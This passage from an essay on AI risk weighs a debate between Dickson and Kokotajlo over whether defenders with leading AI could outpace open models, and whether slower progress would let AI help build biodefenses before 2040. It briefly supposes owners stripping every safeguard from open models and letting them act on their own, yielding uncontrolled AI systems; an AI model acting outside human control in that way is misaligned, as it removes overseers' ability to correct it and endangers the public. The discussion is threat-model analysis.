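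Dickson objects that Kokotajlo's defenders have very little time. He estimates that open models match the leading closed models after about a year, and by most recent measurements the lag is four to eight months. He also expects some owners of open models to remove every safeguard or deliberately let the models act on their own, so the defenders would face uncontrolled AI systems as well as terrorists. Kokotajlo answers that progress at that stage would be so fast that a year's lead would be decisive. That is plausible if superintelligence follows human-level AI within months, as in *AI 2027*. If that step takes several years, open models could reach a dangerous level long before any superintelligent defender existed.

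On a slower path, however, AI could also help with defense. In Plan A, governments and companies have millions of genius-level AIs working for them for several years before superintelligence. These AIs could design vaccines, sensors and filters, and there would be time to manufacture and install them. The annual risk could then fall well before 2040, if governments paid for the work and nobody released a pathogen in the meantime.
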